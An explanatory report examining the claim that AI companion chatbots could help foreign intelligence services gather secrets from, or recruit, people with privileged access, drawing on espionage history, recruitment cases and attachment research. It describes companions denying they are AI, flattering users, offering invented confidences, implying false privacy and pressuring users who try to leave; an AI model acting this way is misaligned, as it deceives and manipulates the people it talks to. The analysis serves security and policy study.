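# AI companions as a means of manipulating people and recruiting insiders

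## AI companions, insiders and the argument that links them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for a continuing relationship, such as friendship or romance. In *Chatbot Honeypot*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, the intelligence analyst Remaya Campbell (2023) describes creating one, a customisable character called Jed, after barely checking who had made the app. That same morning, Jed asked, "So what do you do?" Campbell asks readers to imagine a user who answers with something close to "I work for the government". That user has told a company of unknown ownership where they work, and the companion can ask them tomorrow how their day went.

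Such a user may be an insider, meaning a person with authorised access to an organisation's secrets, systems or premises. Examples include a soldier with a security clearance, an engineer at a chip company and a cleaner with a pass to the server room. If an insider complains to a companion about a delayed project and the complaint reaches a foreign intelligence service, the insider becomes an unwitting source, someone who supplies useful information without knowing that a hostile party receives it. Recruitment goes much further and means getting an insider to supply secrets or perform acts for an outside party over time. People who warn about AI companions have both outcomes in mind, but often don't distinguish between them.

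### How a companion works and what pays for it

Most companions run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model by itself has no fixed character and keeps no record of a user between conversations. The operator, the company that runs the service, supplies the character and the record.

Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software assembles a much longer text and passes it to the model. The text begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. These instructions set the companion's persona, including its name, history, way of talking and perhaps a romantic interest in the user. The software then adds memories from earlier conversations, such as the user's job or last week's quarrel with a sister, followed by the recent conversation and the new message.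 The model generates a reply that fits this text, and the software displays the reply and saves the exchange. The companion's warmth and long memory therefore come from text that the operator stores and can edit.

An AI companion playing a human character can claim to be human. In November 2026 Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, a post for a British information-policy foundation, collected companions' answers to the question "Are you human?" An Oscar Wilde persona on Character.AI, one of the largest services, replied "I am quite human, I assure you". A companion on Nastia, a smaller service, said it was "not quite human". Most users presumably know they are talking to an AI, and Campbell mentioned regular pop-up reminders, but the companion may still deny it.

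How far companions differ from ordinary chatbots is debatable. *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, distinguishes sharply between them. It says ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and complete tasks, whereas Character.AI and Replika exist to sustain emotional relationships by encouraging people to return, remembering personal details and simulating empathy. The distinction is less clear in how people use chatbots. According to *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law-journal article, therapy and companionship became the leading use of generative chatbots in 2025. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) also treats companionship as something that language models in general now provide. For the security argument, a general-purpose assistant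 counts as a companion, even if its maker doesn't call it one, when somebody confides in it every night.

Companions also ask questions without waiting for the user to volunteer anything. Browning describes them asking users personal questions by text, voice note and picture. Jed's question therefore needs no sinister explanation, since a good friend would ask about work. This is part of the difficulty, because a companion gathering information for an intelligence service could start with the same question as one meant to be good company.

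Operators earn money mainly from subscriptions, virtual items and advertising. The Chinese company MiniMax, which makes the companion app Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, uses all three, according to its Hong Kong listing document. Character.AI charges $9.99 a month for faster replies and voice calls and has begun selling advertisements, according to the investor-research site Sacra. All three sources of income reward operators for keeping people talking. These companies hold unusually intimate data, but their revenues are small by the standards of consumer technology. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of US$79 million for the whole company, more than 70% of it from outside China, and Sacra estimated that Character.AI was earning at a rate of $30 million a year in July 2025.

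### How many people use them

Published user counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Browning puts users worldwide in the hundreds of millions. Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, who spend an average of 80 minutes a day on it, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Most of them are Generation Z or younger. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* reported in March 2026 that the company had moved to cap teenagers' hours, ban open-ended chats for them and phase out their access, so that audience may have changed since.

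The most reliable user figures come from MiniMax, which had to disclose them to investors. In the first nine months of 2025, it averaged 27.6 million monthly users and about 1.77 million paying users across all its consumer products. These include a video generator, so Talkie and Xingye account for only part of the totals. In *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast SpyCast, former CIA officer Chip Usher estimated that Talkie had about 11 million American users. He also said Xiaoice, a long-established Chinese companion, had about 660 million users, but gave no source.

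Sexually explicit services may be larger than any of the others. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives 100 million monthly users for Janitor.AI and 50 million for SpicyChat.ai. Website figures that large probably count visits rather than separate people. The essay gives 20 million for CrushOn.AI, which former staff of the Chinese company ByteDance founded.

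In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, according to jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter*. None of these figures separates out people with security clearances or other insiders.

### Who made the argument, and what they claimed

The security argument goes back at least to July 2023, when Campbell published the essay about Jed. A few months earlier, American authorities had accused Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman, of leaking classified documents to an online chat group of friends. Campbell thought that some of the friends in such chats would soon be software. Users were already telling companions things they had told nobody else. Records of their complaints about work, or sexual pictures that could be used to blackmail them, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. People with security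 clearances might find a companion especially attractive, because their employers discourage them from discussing their work, or the strain of it, with anyone in their private lives. Campbell called such a person an "unwitting leaker", a new kind of insider threat.

Campbell saw "no indication" that the most popular apps were exploiting anyone, and worried more that a malicious app could hide among imitations from little-known developers. The title refers to the honey trap, a romantic or sexual approach made to obtain secrets or leverage, but the essay is about leaks and blackmail material. Campbell did not claim that a companion could talk someone into spying.

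The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that makes recommendations on national competitiveness in AI, developed that bolder claim. Its first contribution, *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), is about intelligence work rather than companion apps. SCSP argued that AI could take over much of the work of case officers, the intelligence officers who find, recruit and direct human sources. In its view, AI could sift data for people with access and a grievance, build psychological profiles, and hold hundreds of friendly conversations at once through invented personas. SCSP expected China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to start using AI to look for recruits inside American agencies.

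Yet SCSP also wrote that no algorithm can win the kind of trust that leads someone to turn against their own country, because this takes empathy, intuition and other skills that SCSP regards as uniquely human. That claim is hard to reconcile with a scenario in the same document, in which a machine chats with a target for months until it has established trust. SCSP resolves the tension by keeping a human officer in charge of the final approach. The scenario also differs from the use of a companion app, because SCSP's machine seeks out a chosen target and passes for a person, while companion users come of their own accord and usually know that the friend is artificial.

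Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA and leads SCSP's work on intelligence, connected the two. While the study was under way, a manufacturer added conversational AI to a music device in his ten-year-old son's bedroom, and the boy told his mother that it was the most sympathetic friend he had. By early 2026 SCSP was warning about companions directly, and its Substack post presented them as a new way for adversaries to recruit vulnerable people into espionage. NewsUSA's *What AI Companions Mean for National Security* (2026), which summarised the post for local news sites, says that companions gain trust by agreeing with and flattering the user, drawing out confidences (sometimes offering a made-up one in return), and giving an often false impression of privacy.

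On SpyCast in March 2026, Usher compared AI companions to case officers, saying that both learn about a person, work out what motivates them and find their weak points. He added that a human officer can meet only so many people in a day, while a computer system can meet tens of thousands. Asked whether this was already happening, he said he worried that Chinese services were thinking about it and might soon deploy companions that only looked commercial. He described no cases and said he had no specific evidence about North Korea.

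Others have been less guarded. ChinaTalk predicts that by 2030 the most effective intelligence operations will run through companions, which could find out who has access to classified programmes, who is bitter about a missed promotion, and what to say to persuade that person to betray their country. FDD, writing in July 2026, was closer to Usher in its caution. It asked American agencies to assess whether a foreign power could exploit companion platforms, and cited no case of one doing so. Some of this literature, including E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy*, is mainly about steering public opinion, which would depend on different conditions from recruiting a single insider.

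### The argument in five premises

The authors rarely lay out their reasoning step by step. Put together, it comes to this:

1. Some people with access to secrets become attached to AI companions.
2. Attachment makes them disclose more and comply more.
3. A hostile party can control the companion or read its conversations.
4. That party can turn the disclosure and compliance into secrets or betrayal.
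5. This works well enough, compared with existing methods, to be worth doing.

In the first premise, attachment means an emotional bond in which the user seeks closeness and comfort from the companion and is distressed by losing it. Heavy use alone is not attachment. The second premise combines two effects, self-disclosure (telling another party personal or private facts) and compliance (doing what the companion suggests). Either could occur without the other. For example, a user might confide in a companion every evening but ignore all its advice.

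The third premise concerns the controller, meaning whoever decides what a companion says or can read its conversations. This might be the operator, a state that can compel the operator, an intruder, the author of a persona or, in principle, the model itself. The power to read conversations is separate from the power to steer them. For example, a thief who steals a database of past conversations can read them but can't influence future ones.

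The fourth premise moves from private information to secret information, and knowing the details of somebody's divorce is still a long way from obtaining a classified document. The fifth compares companions with the methods intelligence services already have, including flattery, money, love affairs and hacking. A companion has to be useful enough to justify adding it to them.

Passive collection, in which a hostile party reads what users type, needs only part of this chain. Someone with access has to mention something useful, and the hostile party has to be able to see it. Attachment helps because attached users may say more, but a bored official with no feelings for the chatbot could let slip the same fact. Users don't have to comply with any request, and the controller doesn't have to write any dialogue. Reading conversations also takes few resources once the hostile party can see them,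 which makes the fifth premise easier to meet.

Recruitment through the companion needs all five premises in their stronger form. The user must comply as well as disclose, and betray their employer as well as leak, while the recruiter must be able to steer the conversations as well as read them. In an invented example, 10,000 people with access use a companion service. One in ten becomes attached, one in ten of those discusses work in usable detail, and one in ten of those would act against their employer when asked. Someone reading the conversations then has at least 100 useful sources, but a recruiter has ten candidates. Ten may be plenty for a recruiter who will take any insider, but they are little use to one who wants a particular engineer in a particular laboratory, because every step then has to hold for that one person.

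A mixed method falls between the two: the companion's records show who has access and who is unhappy, and a human case officer makes the approach. This method requires users to disclose information to the companion but not to obey it, because the case officer does the persuading.

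## How intelligence services recruit insiders, and the part love plays

Usher compares AI companions with case officers, who recruit agents, the people who spy for them. The CIA teaches recruitment as a sequence of stages. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, the former case officer Mulligan (2026) lists five: spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle. Burkett's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, includes a final stage, in which the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the relationship.

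### The recruitment cycle

Spotting means finding someone who can supply information that analysts or policymakers want, so the officer has to know what is worth having. Mulligan doubts that most officers would notice a mention of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, so they might pass over the engineer who brought it up. In the assessment stage, the officer checks whether the person has the access their job title suggests, and starts to work out what motivates them, where they are vulnerable and whether they are suited to spying.

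Development is usually the longest stage. The officer befriends the person and makes small requests to see how they respond. Burkett describes the officer moving from associate to friend to confidant, until the person believes the officer may be the only one who truly understands them. A classic early request is for an internal telephone directory. It is worth little, but someone who has handed over one non-public document finds it easier to hand over another.

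At the recruitment stage, the person agrees to spy because they have decided that the benefits outweigh the risk of prison, a lost career and perhaps a lost family. American officers in the Second World War learned to leave themselves a way out in case the person refused. The officer then handles the agent for as long as the agent is useful. This means explaining what information the service wants, teaching the agent to deliver it safely, questioning them about it and keeping them calm.

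*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes a case that followed these stages closely. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese intelligence officer, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking of retiring and hoped for a well-paid consulting job. Kuo said he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need a partner. He took Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling there. Kuo asked first for reports that anyone could read, then for restricted ones and finally for classified ones. A hidden FBI camera filmed him putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Kuo had led Bergersen to believe the information was going to Taiwan, a deception intelligence officers call a false flag. Bergersen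 went to prison for 57 months.

Many spies skip most of these stages by volunteering. *The art of agent-running*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, contrasts such "walk-ins" with agents whom an officer has led slowly towards a formal pitch. It suggests that the slow route has an advantage, because the loyalty built up on the way carries over into the spying.

### MICE and RASCLS

Burkett writes that a case officer asked why people spy will answer "MICE", which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold secrets to Moscow for an estimated $2.7 million. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction and took no salary. Compromise covers blackmail and other coercion. Ego covers vanity and resentment, such as that of an officer passed over for promotion.

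In 2026, Mulligan still treats MICE as the standard account, but qualifies it for people who work on AI, many of whom feel conflicted about their work. Some would respond to an appeal about beating China, but others would find that trivial compared with the danger they think AI poses to everyone, and would want to hear how a country plans to make AI safe.

Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness. It lists weaknesses that might lead someone to start spying but doesn't explain well why they continue for decades, and it encourages officers to treat agents as flawed people who need controlling. Burkett's main example is Ames, who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make one exchange for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and then told him that the KGB's one concern was his safety. Cherkashin said that to protect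 him, the KGB needed to know which of its own people might tell the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had come to the embassy for money, but Cherkashin got the list by appearing to look after him. The story comes from Cherkashin's memoir, so he may have exaggerated his skill.

Burkett proposes RASCLS as a replacement, for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. These are six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to say yes. Reciprocation is the urge to return a favour, so an officer may begin by helping with a visa. Authority comes from seeming to have a powerful organisation behind you. Scarcity makes an opportunity look more valuable because it will soon pass. Commitment and consistency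 refer to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done, so someone who has handed over a telephone directory may later hand over a secret file. Liking grows out of shared interests, similar backgrounds and flattery. Social proof is the reassurance that others have done the same.

RASCLS rests on decades of experiments, as Burkett says, but those experiments studied ordinary compliance. In one of Cialdini's illustrations, a Boy Scout offers him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, as a concession, a one-dollar chocolate bar. Cialdini buys two bars, although he doesn't like chocolate. To show that the same pressures can sustain years of treason, Burkett relies on anecdotes about famous spies. One is about Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer whom the CIA paid in the 1950s. Burkett believes Popov spied partly because his case officer reminded him strongly of an older brother.

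Neither MICE nor RASCLS has a separate category for love. Under MICE, an affair usually counts as compromise, because the recruiter can use it to threaten the person. Under RASCLS, love would be an extreme form of liking, and the person would cooperate out of affection. The difference matters for AI companions because a controller might exploit a user's attachment without making a threat.

### What 209 American cases show

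The fullest public evidence on why people spy comes from PERSEREC, a research centre that the Defense Department founded in 1986 after the discovery of a spy ring in the US Navy. It has kept a database of American spies for decades. Its first report, in 1992, covered 117 people, and the fourth, by Herbig, covers 209 who began between 1947 and 2015. Most passed secrets to foreign governments, but the 209 also include leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls.

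Of the 207 spies whose route into spying Herbig could establish, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of those 87, friends recruited 22, and relatives recruited eight. The case officer who finds and wins over a stranger, to whom people compare AI companions, therefore accounts for at most a little over a quarter of these cases.

Herbig's coders recorded every motive they could identify, so one person may appear in several rows of this table.

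| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 17 | 18 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 22 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Thrills | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Coercion | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Money is the most common motive in every period, although 68% of the most recent group never received any. Divided loyalties, meaning a stronger commitment to another country or cause, have become almost as common. The listed motive closest to love is ingratiation, the wish to win or keep the favour of a relative, friend or handler. It played some part for six people in the earliest group and for 22 in the latest, about a third of that group.

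That rise is easy to overinterpret, because ingratiation was the sole or main motive for only seven of the 22, and the category is broad. It includes Ames's wife, who helped her husband, a son who helped his imprisoned father, and a sailor who wanted to help al-Qaeda. Few of these people had fallen for a spy. Herbig observes that they all saw themselves as helping someone, which is more comfortable than seeing oneself as a traitor.

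Coercion, by contrast, has declined as a motive, and after 1979 nobody in the database spied mainly because of it. Herbig attributes this to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, which freed relatives whom the Soviet bloc could once have threatened, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which removed a common ground for blackmail. Burkett objects to coercion on practical grounds, because coerced agents tend to be resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. The CIA discourages its officers from using coercion.

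Herbig also looked for personal crises in the six months before each person began spying. Debt was the most common, affecting 68 of the 209. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had started an affair, 19 had separated or divorced, and seven had lost a relative or close friend. These counts overlap and are probably too low, because the press reports and court papers they are based on often leave out private life. Many people with security clearances get divorced or fall into debt without betraying anyone, and the study has no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much a crisis raises the risk. They still give a recruiter reason to want to know about a crisis, and people tell AI companions about their marriages and money worries.

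Once the spying has begun, a different kind of closeness can develop. Spies can tell almost nobody what they are doing, and many come to depend on the handler who shares the secret. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen volunteered to spy for Moscow and communicated with his handlers through letters and packages left at hiding places, never meeting them as their agent. In March 2000, after they failed to reply, he wrote to them, "I hate silence". Herbig compares another of his letters to those of a lover who fears rejection. Hanssen had become attached to people he knew almost entirely through writing. The bond doesn't have to be romantic. Engelsberg Ideas reports that one CIA officer, Jerry O'Shea, used to pray with an agent whose country forbade religion, and that this became an integral part of their relationship.

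### Blackmail, elicitation and the Romeo spies

An intelligence service can use intimacy in three ways, which popular accounts of honey traps often fail to distinguish. In blackmail, the service threatens to expose the affair. In elicitation, the lover draws out information in conversation, and the target never learns why. In recruitment, the target spies knowingly, partly because of the relationship.

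*The spy who loved me?* (2026), a news feature on the history of the honey trap, recounts how the KGB photographed John Vassall, a British embassy clerk, with men in Moscow and used the pictures to blackmail him into spying. The KGB took a subtler approach with the French ambassador Maurice Dejean. It arranged for him to have an affair with a Russian woman, and a man posing as her husband then threatened a scandal. A Soviet official whom Dejean took for a friend offered to keep the affair quiet, so that Dejean would feel grateful rather than trapped. France recalled him in 1964, before the KGB had got much from him.

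Elicitation is harder to establish because it leaves little evidence of what the target understood. Herbig counts Donald Keyser, a senior State Department official, among those who wanted to help someone, because he thought he was helping his lover with her graduate research, though she was an intelligence officer. Keyser admitted to taking classified documents home and lying about the relationship, but denied spying.

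A recent allegation can't yet be placed in any of the three groups. According to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker in November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a businesswoman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that any secrets were compromised.

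East Germany went furthest in using love to recruit insiders. Markus Wolf, who ran its foreign intelligence service for more than three decades, sent men to West Germany to court single women with access to secrets, many of them secretaries in government ministries. The press called these men Romeos. Wolf wrote in his memoir, *Man Without a Face* (1997), that history might remember him mainly for perfecting the use of sex in spying.

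One of the best-documented of these women, Gabriele Gast, was a West German doctoral student when she travelled to the East German city of Karl-Marx-Stadt in 1968 to do research. There she met a man who called himself Karl-Heinz Schmidt and worked for Wolf's service. They began a relationship, and she had to cooperate with the service to keep seeing him. Gast had no secrets to give yet, so the service waited until 1973, when she joined the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence agency, as an analyst. She rose to a senior post covering the Soviet Union, and copies of her work went to Wolf.

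Schmidt was only part of the reason Gast kept working as an agent. She had political convictions, and Wolf met her in person several times because, he wrote, she needed to feel wanted. Love had brought her in, but ideology, recognition and the attention of an important man helped keep her there, much as Burkett's argument would predict. Recruiting her this way also took a lot of time and effort, because East Germany had to supply a real man, arrange years of visits and wait half a decade for any results.

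### David Slater and other online romances

An online romance can work much faster, as the case of David Slater shows. Slater retired from the US Army as a lieutenant colonel at the end of 2020. In August 2021 he took a civilian job with the Air Force at US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which oversees America's nuclear forces. In his first week he signed a secrecy agreement and completed seven training courses on protecting classified information, two of them about counterintelligence. From about February 2022 he attended briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine, some of them classified Top Secret. Over the same period he was writing to someone on a foreign dating site who said she was a woman living in Ukraine.

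*United States of America vs. David Franklin Slater* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, quotes nine of her messages. On 7 March she asked whether he trusted an American intelligence report that all the Russian troops were now inside Ukraine. On 11 March she asked what was on the screens in the "special room". On 15 March she told him he had been the first to mention a train journey by NATO members, which had only just reached the Ukrainian news, and called him "my secret informant love". On 18 March she asked whether NATO and President Biden had a secret plan "to help us". On 23 March she called him her "secret agent".

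According to the indictment, Slater sent her classified information about military targets on 28 March and about Russian military capabilities on 13 April. The next day she thanked him for news that two American officials were going to Kyiv. On 21 April she noted that he was working in the operations centre that day and suggested there must be a lot of interesting news there. His job in the classified area ended that month.

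She barely disguised what she wanted from Slater. She put endearments and questions in the same messages and gave him a pet name that referred to his disclosures. He could also have told himself that he was helping Ukraine, which his own government was arming, but no court record gives his reasons, and the indictment mentions no payment.

The U.S. Department of Justice's July 2025 plea announcement, *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, still says only that the contact "claimed to be" a woman in Ukraine. The local US attorney called the contact "an unknown online personality". The contact may have been a Russian officer, a swindler or the woman she claimed to be. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Slater to 70 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $25,000 fine, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*.

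Slater knew the information was secret and kept supplying it, so the case went beyond elicitation and was in effect recruitment. Nobody seems to have made a formal pitch, and he may never have known whom he was working for. The case is strong evidence that affection from a stranger online can lead a trained officer to give up secrets within weeks. Prosecutors have never shown that an intelligence service was involved, so it is weaker evidence about intelligence services.

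The link to a hostile organisation is much clearer in the case of Mariam Thompson, a contract linguist with American special forces in Iraq. In 2017 she began talking to a Lebanese man by video call, and she developed a romantic interest in him. He recruited her after more than two years of conversation. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, he asked her who had helped the Americans target the general. Thompson gave him information identifying at least eight secret human sources, and she admitted that she had understood it was meant for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In 2021 a court sentenced her to 23 years in prison.

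The Indian case of Pradeep Kurulkar looks more like elicitation. Kurulkar ran a defence research laboratory in Pune until his arrest in May 2023. Police allege that he discussed missiles and other weapons projects with "Zara Dasgupta", who said she was a software engineer in Britain. Investigators traced her messages to Pakistan. If the allegation is true, he may have believed he was impressing an admirer.

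Slater, Thompson and Kurulkar were all about 60 when these conversations took place, and half of the Americans in Herbig's latest group were at least 40 when they began spying. These ages don't fit well with a warning about apps whose best-known audience is under 30, because the people with the most valuable access tend to be well into their careers.

### Job offers on LinkedIn

In many online approaches to insiders, the recruiter poses as a headhunter or consultant on LinkedIn and offers paid work, with no romance involved. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2023 that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

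The method predates the website. Before Kuo found Bergersen, he had persuaded a retired Air Force officer, James Fondren, to write "opinion papers" for a contact in China at $800 to $1,500 each. Fondren later returned to a government job with a Top Secret clearance and kept writing the papers, now using classified reports. Because each paper looked like consulting work, he never had to decide at any one point to become a spy.

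LinkedIn makes the early stages much easier. Users publish their employers, job titles and sometimes their clearances, so a recruiter can do most of the spotting by reading profiles. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student who worked for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances. He looked for people who were short of money or unhappy at work, then paid some of them to write reports for clients he said were in Asia. An American court sentenced him to 14 months in prison in 2020. Most of the people who sent CVs were at most spotted as possible targets, but Yeo used elicitation on those who wrote reports without knowing who would read them.

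Chinese intelligence recruited Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, without a love affair. A recruiter contacted him through LinkedIn in February 2017, when he was deep in debt. Within months Mallory had travelled to Shanghai, accepted $25,000 and sent classified documents over a phone his recruiters had given him. He received a 20-year sentence.

A job offer gives a stranger a good excuse to ask about someone's work, and the person can get used to the money. But it also leaves a trail of payments, and a cautious person can check whether the company exists. A lover can ask about work without an excuse and may not have to pay anything, but has to keep up the affection for weeks or years. Usher's worry about scale therefore applies more strongly to romance than to job offers, which recruiters can already send out by the thousand.

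### The cases nobody caught

All these cases are seriously flawed as evidence because they are only the ones that became public. Herbig's database contains only spies who were identified, and some kinds of spy are easier to identify than others. For example, the FBI is known to watch embassies, so a volunteer who walks into one is easier to catch than a recruit whose handler has taught them to be careful. Volunteers may therefore make up a smaller share of all spies than of known ones. Romance by dating site may also look clumsier than it usually is, because a case is easier to prosecute when the contact has put "secret agent" in writing.

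Gast's case shows how long a well-run agent can stay hidden. West German security did not find her in her 17 years at the BND. She was exposed in 1990 because East Germany was collapsing and one of Wolf's former officers gave her away. A court sentenced her to six years and nine months. Services that still operate have not had their methods exposed to the same extent.

Failed attempts are also missing from the record. Nobody knows how many lonely officials a Romeo courted without result, or how many people on dating sites stopped replying when the questions turned to work. Without those numbers, researchers can't calculate how often recruitment through love succeeds or compare it with recruitment through money. Elicitation is probably the least visible method. A person who told an attentive friend too much, and never learned who the friend was, doesn't know there is anything to confess, and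 there may be no court record for researchers to count.

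## How attached people become to AI companions

The first premise of the security argument is that people with access to secrets can become attached to software. Hanssen became attached to his handlers through letters, but those handlers were human. Most of the research is on the general public or people who already love a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about insiders.

### Attachment, dependence, trust and frequent use

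Psychologists first used the idea of attachment to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later extended it to adult love, pets and celebrities. They look for four markers. Three are the closeness, comfort and distress at loss already described, and the fourth is drawing enough confidence from the bond to get on with the rest of life. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) finds signs of all four among companion users, but calls the evidence for the fourth tentative. As an example of staying close, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked.

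Dependence goes further than attachment and means use that a person finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life. Most people are attached to their friends without being dependent in this sense. Trust and heavy use do not require attachment. Someone can rely on a chatbot's tax advice without caring if the service closes, and a translator who has ChatGPT open all day may feel nothing for it.

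Researchers don't always separate attachment from dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used two relevant questionnaires. The "emotional dependence" questionnaire covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, so it partly measures attachment. The "problematic use" questionnaire covers compulsive use with bad consequences, which is closer to dependence. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) lists a newer scale, by Yankouskaya and colleagues, that separates relying on a language model for tasks from relying on it for a relationship.

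People may also be reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they would miss a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) therefore also tested behaviour in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked participants every week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and at the end of the month let them choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

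### Why people bond with a chatbot

De Freitas argues that AI companions combine qualities that other objects of attachment have only in part. A pet is affectionate and doesn't judge, but it can't discuss a bad day at work. A friend can, but is sometimes asleep, busy or critical. An AI companion answers at any hour, seems to understand and nearly always takes the user's side. Constant availability is the most obvious of these qualities and one of the hardest to test, because every version of a chatbot in an experiment is available on demand.

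An AI's memory of past conversations seems to have little effect on how attached users become. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants an AI with this memory and others one without it. Participants easily noticed the difference, but it barely affected their attachment. They also thought warmer versions knew them better, even when those versions had no memory. The study lasted four weeks, which may be too short to show an effect, since a user with two years of shared history has more to lose.

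The evidence for affirmation is stronger. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no AI. By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. That is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the feeling of being understood accounted for more than half of it. This feeling grew from session to session, even though the software erased the conversation history each time. When another 500 people tried all three styles without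 labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

Companions can also confide in users, which invites users to confide in return. Kirk's relationship-seeking models did this, but they also joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences, so the trial can't show which of these behaviors had the effect.

People readily see a mind behind fluent language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace this back to ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users credited a simple program with understanding. They doubt that knowing they are talking to a computer is enough to stop people from doing this. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites the term "dual consciousness" for the resulting state of mind, in which users know that a chatbot can't care about them but feel close to it anyway. These users already accept that their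 companion is an AI, so a pop-up reminder of that gives them no new information.

However, making a chatbot more human-like doesn't always strengthen people's attachment to it. In Kirk's trial, attachment peaked with moderately warm models and fell when warmth became extreme. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people who talked to an expressive voice than among those who typed.

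Some users also want to look after their companion. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who feel guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting one. One user worried about how the chatbot would cope if they could no longer talk to it. De Freitas thinks this makes leaving harder, because the user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them. Some apps exploit this when users try to say goodbye. De Freitas offers the wider theory as predictions for others to test, and Knox and colleagues call their causal claims speculative.

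### What happened when researchers assigned people a chatbot

The OpenAI and MIT trial asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned them to type or speak, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the score for problematic use was even lower. People who talked for longer each day ended the month more dependent, as did those who trusted the chatbot more and those who had used companion apps before. These are correlations, and participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them dependent, or people prone to dependence may have talked more. OpenAI's report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), covers the same 981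 people, so its results aren't independent confirmation.

Unlike the trial described above, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that did not use a chatbot. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task affected their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

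That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companions hook most people who try them. But the researchers had asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the relationship shallow. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people who used chatbots for social and emotional conversation became more attached but not more dependent.

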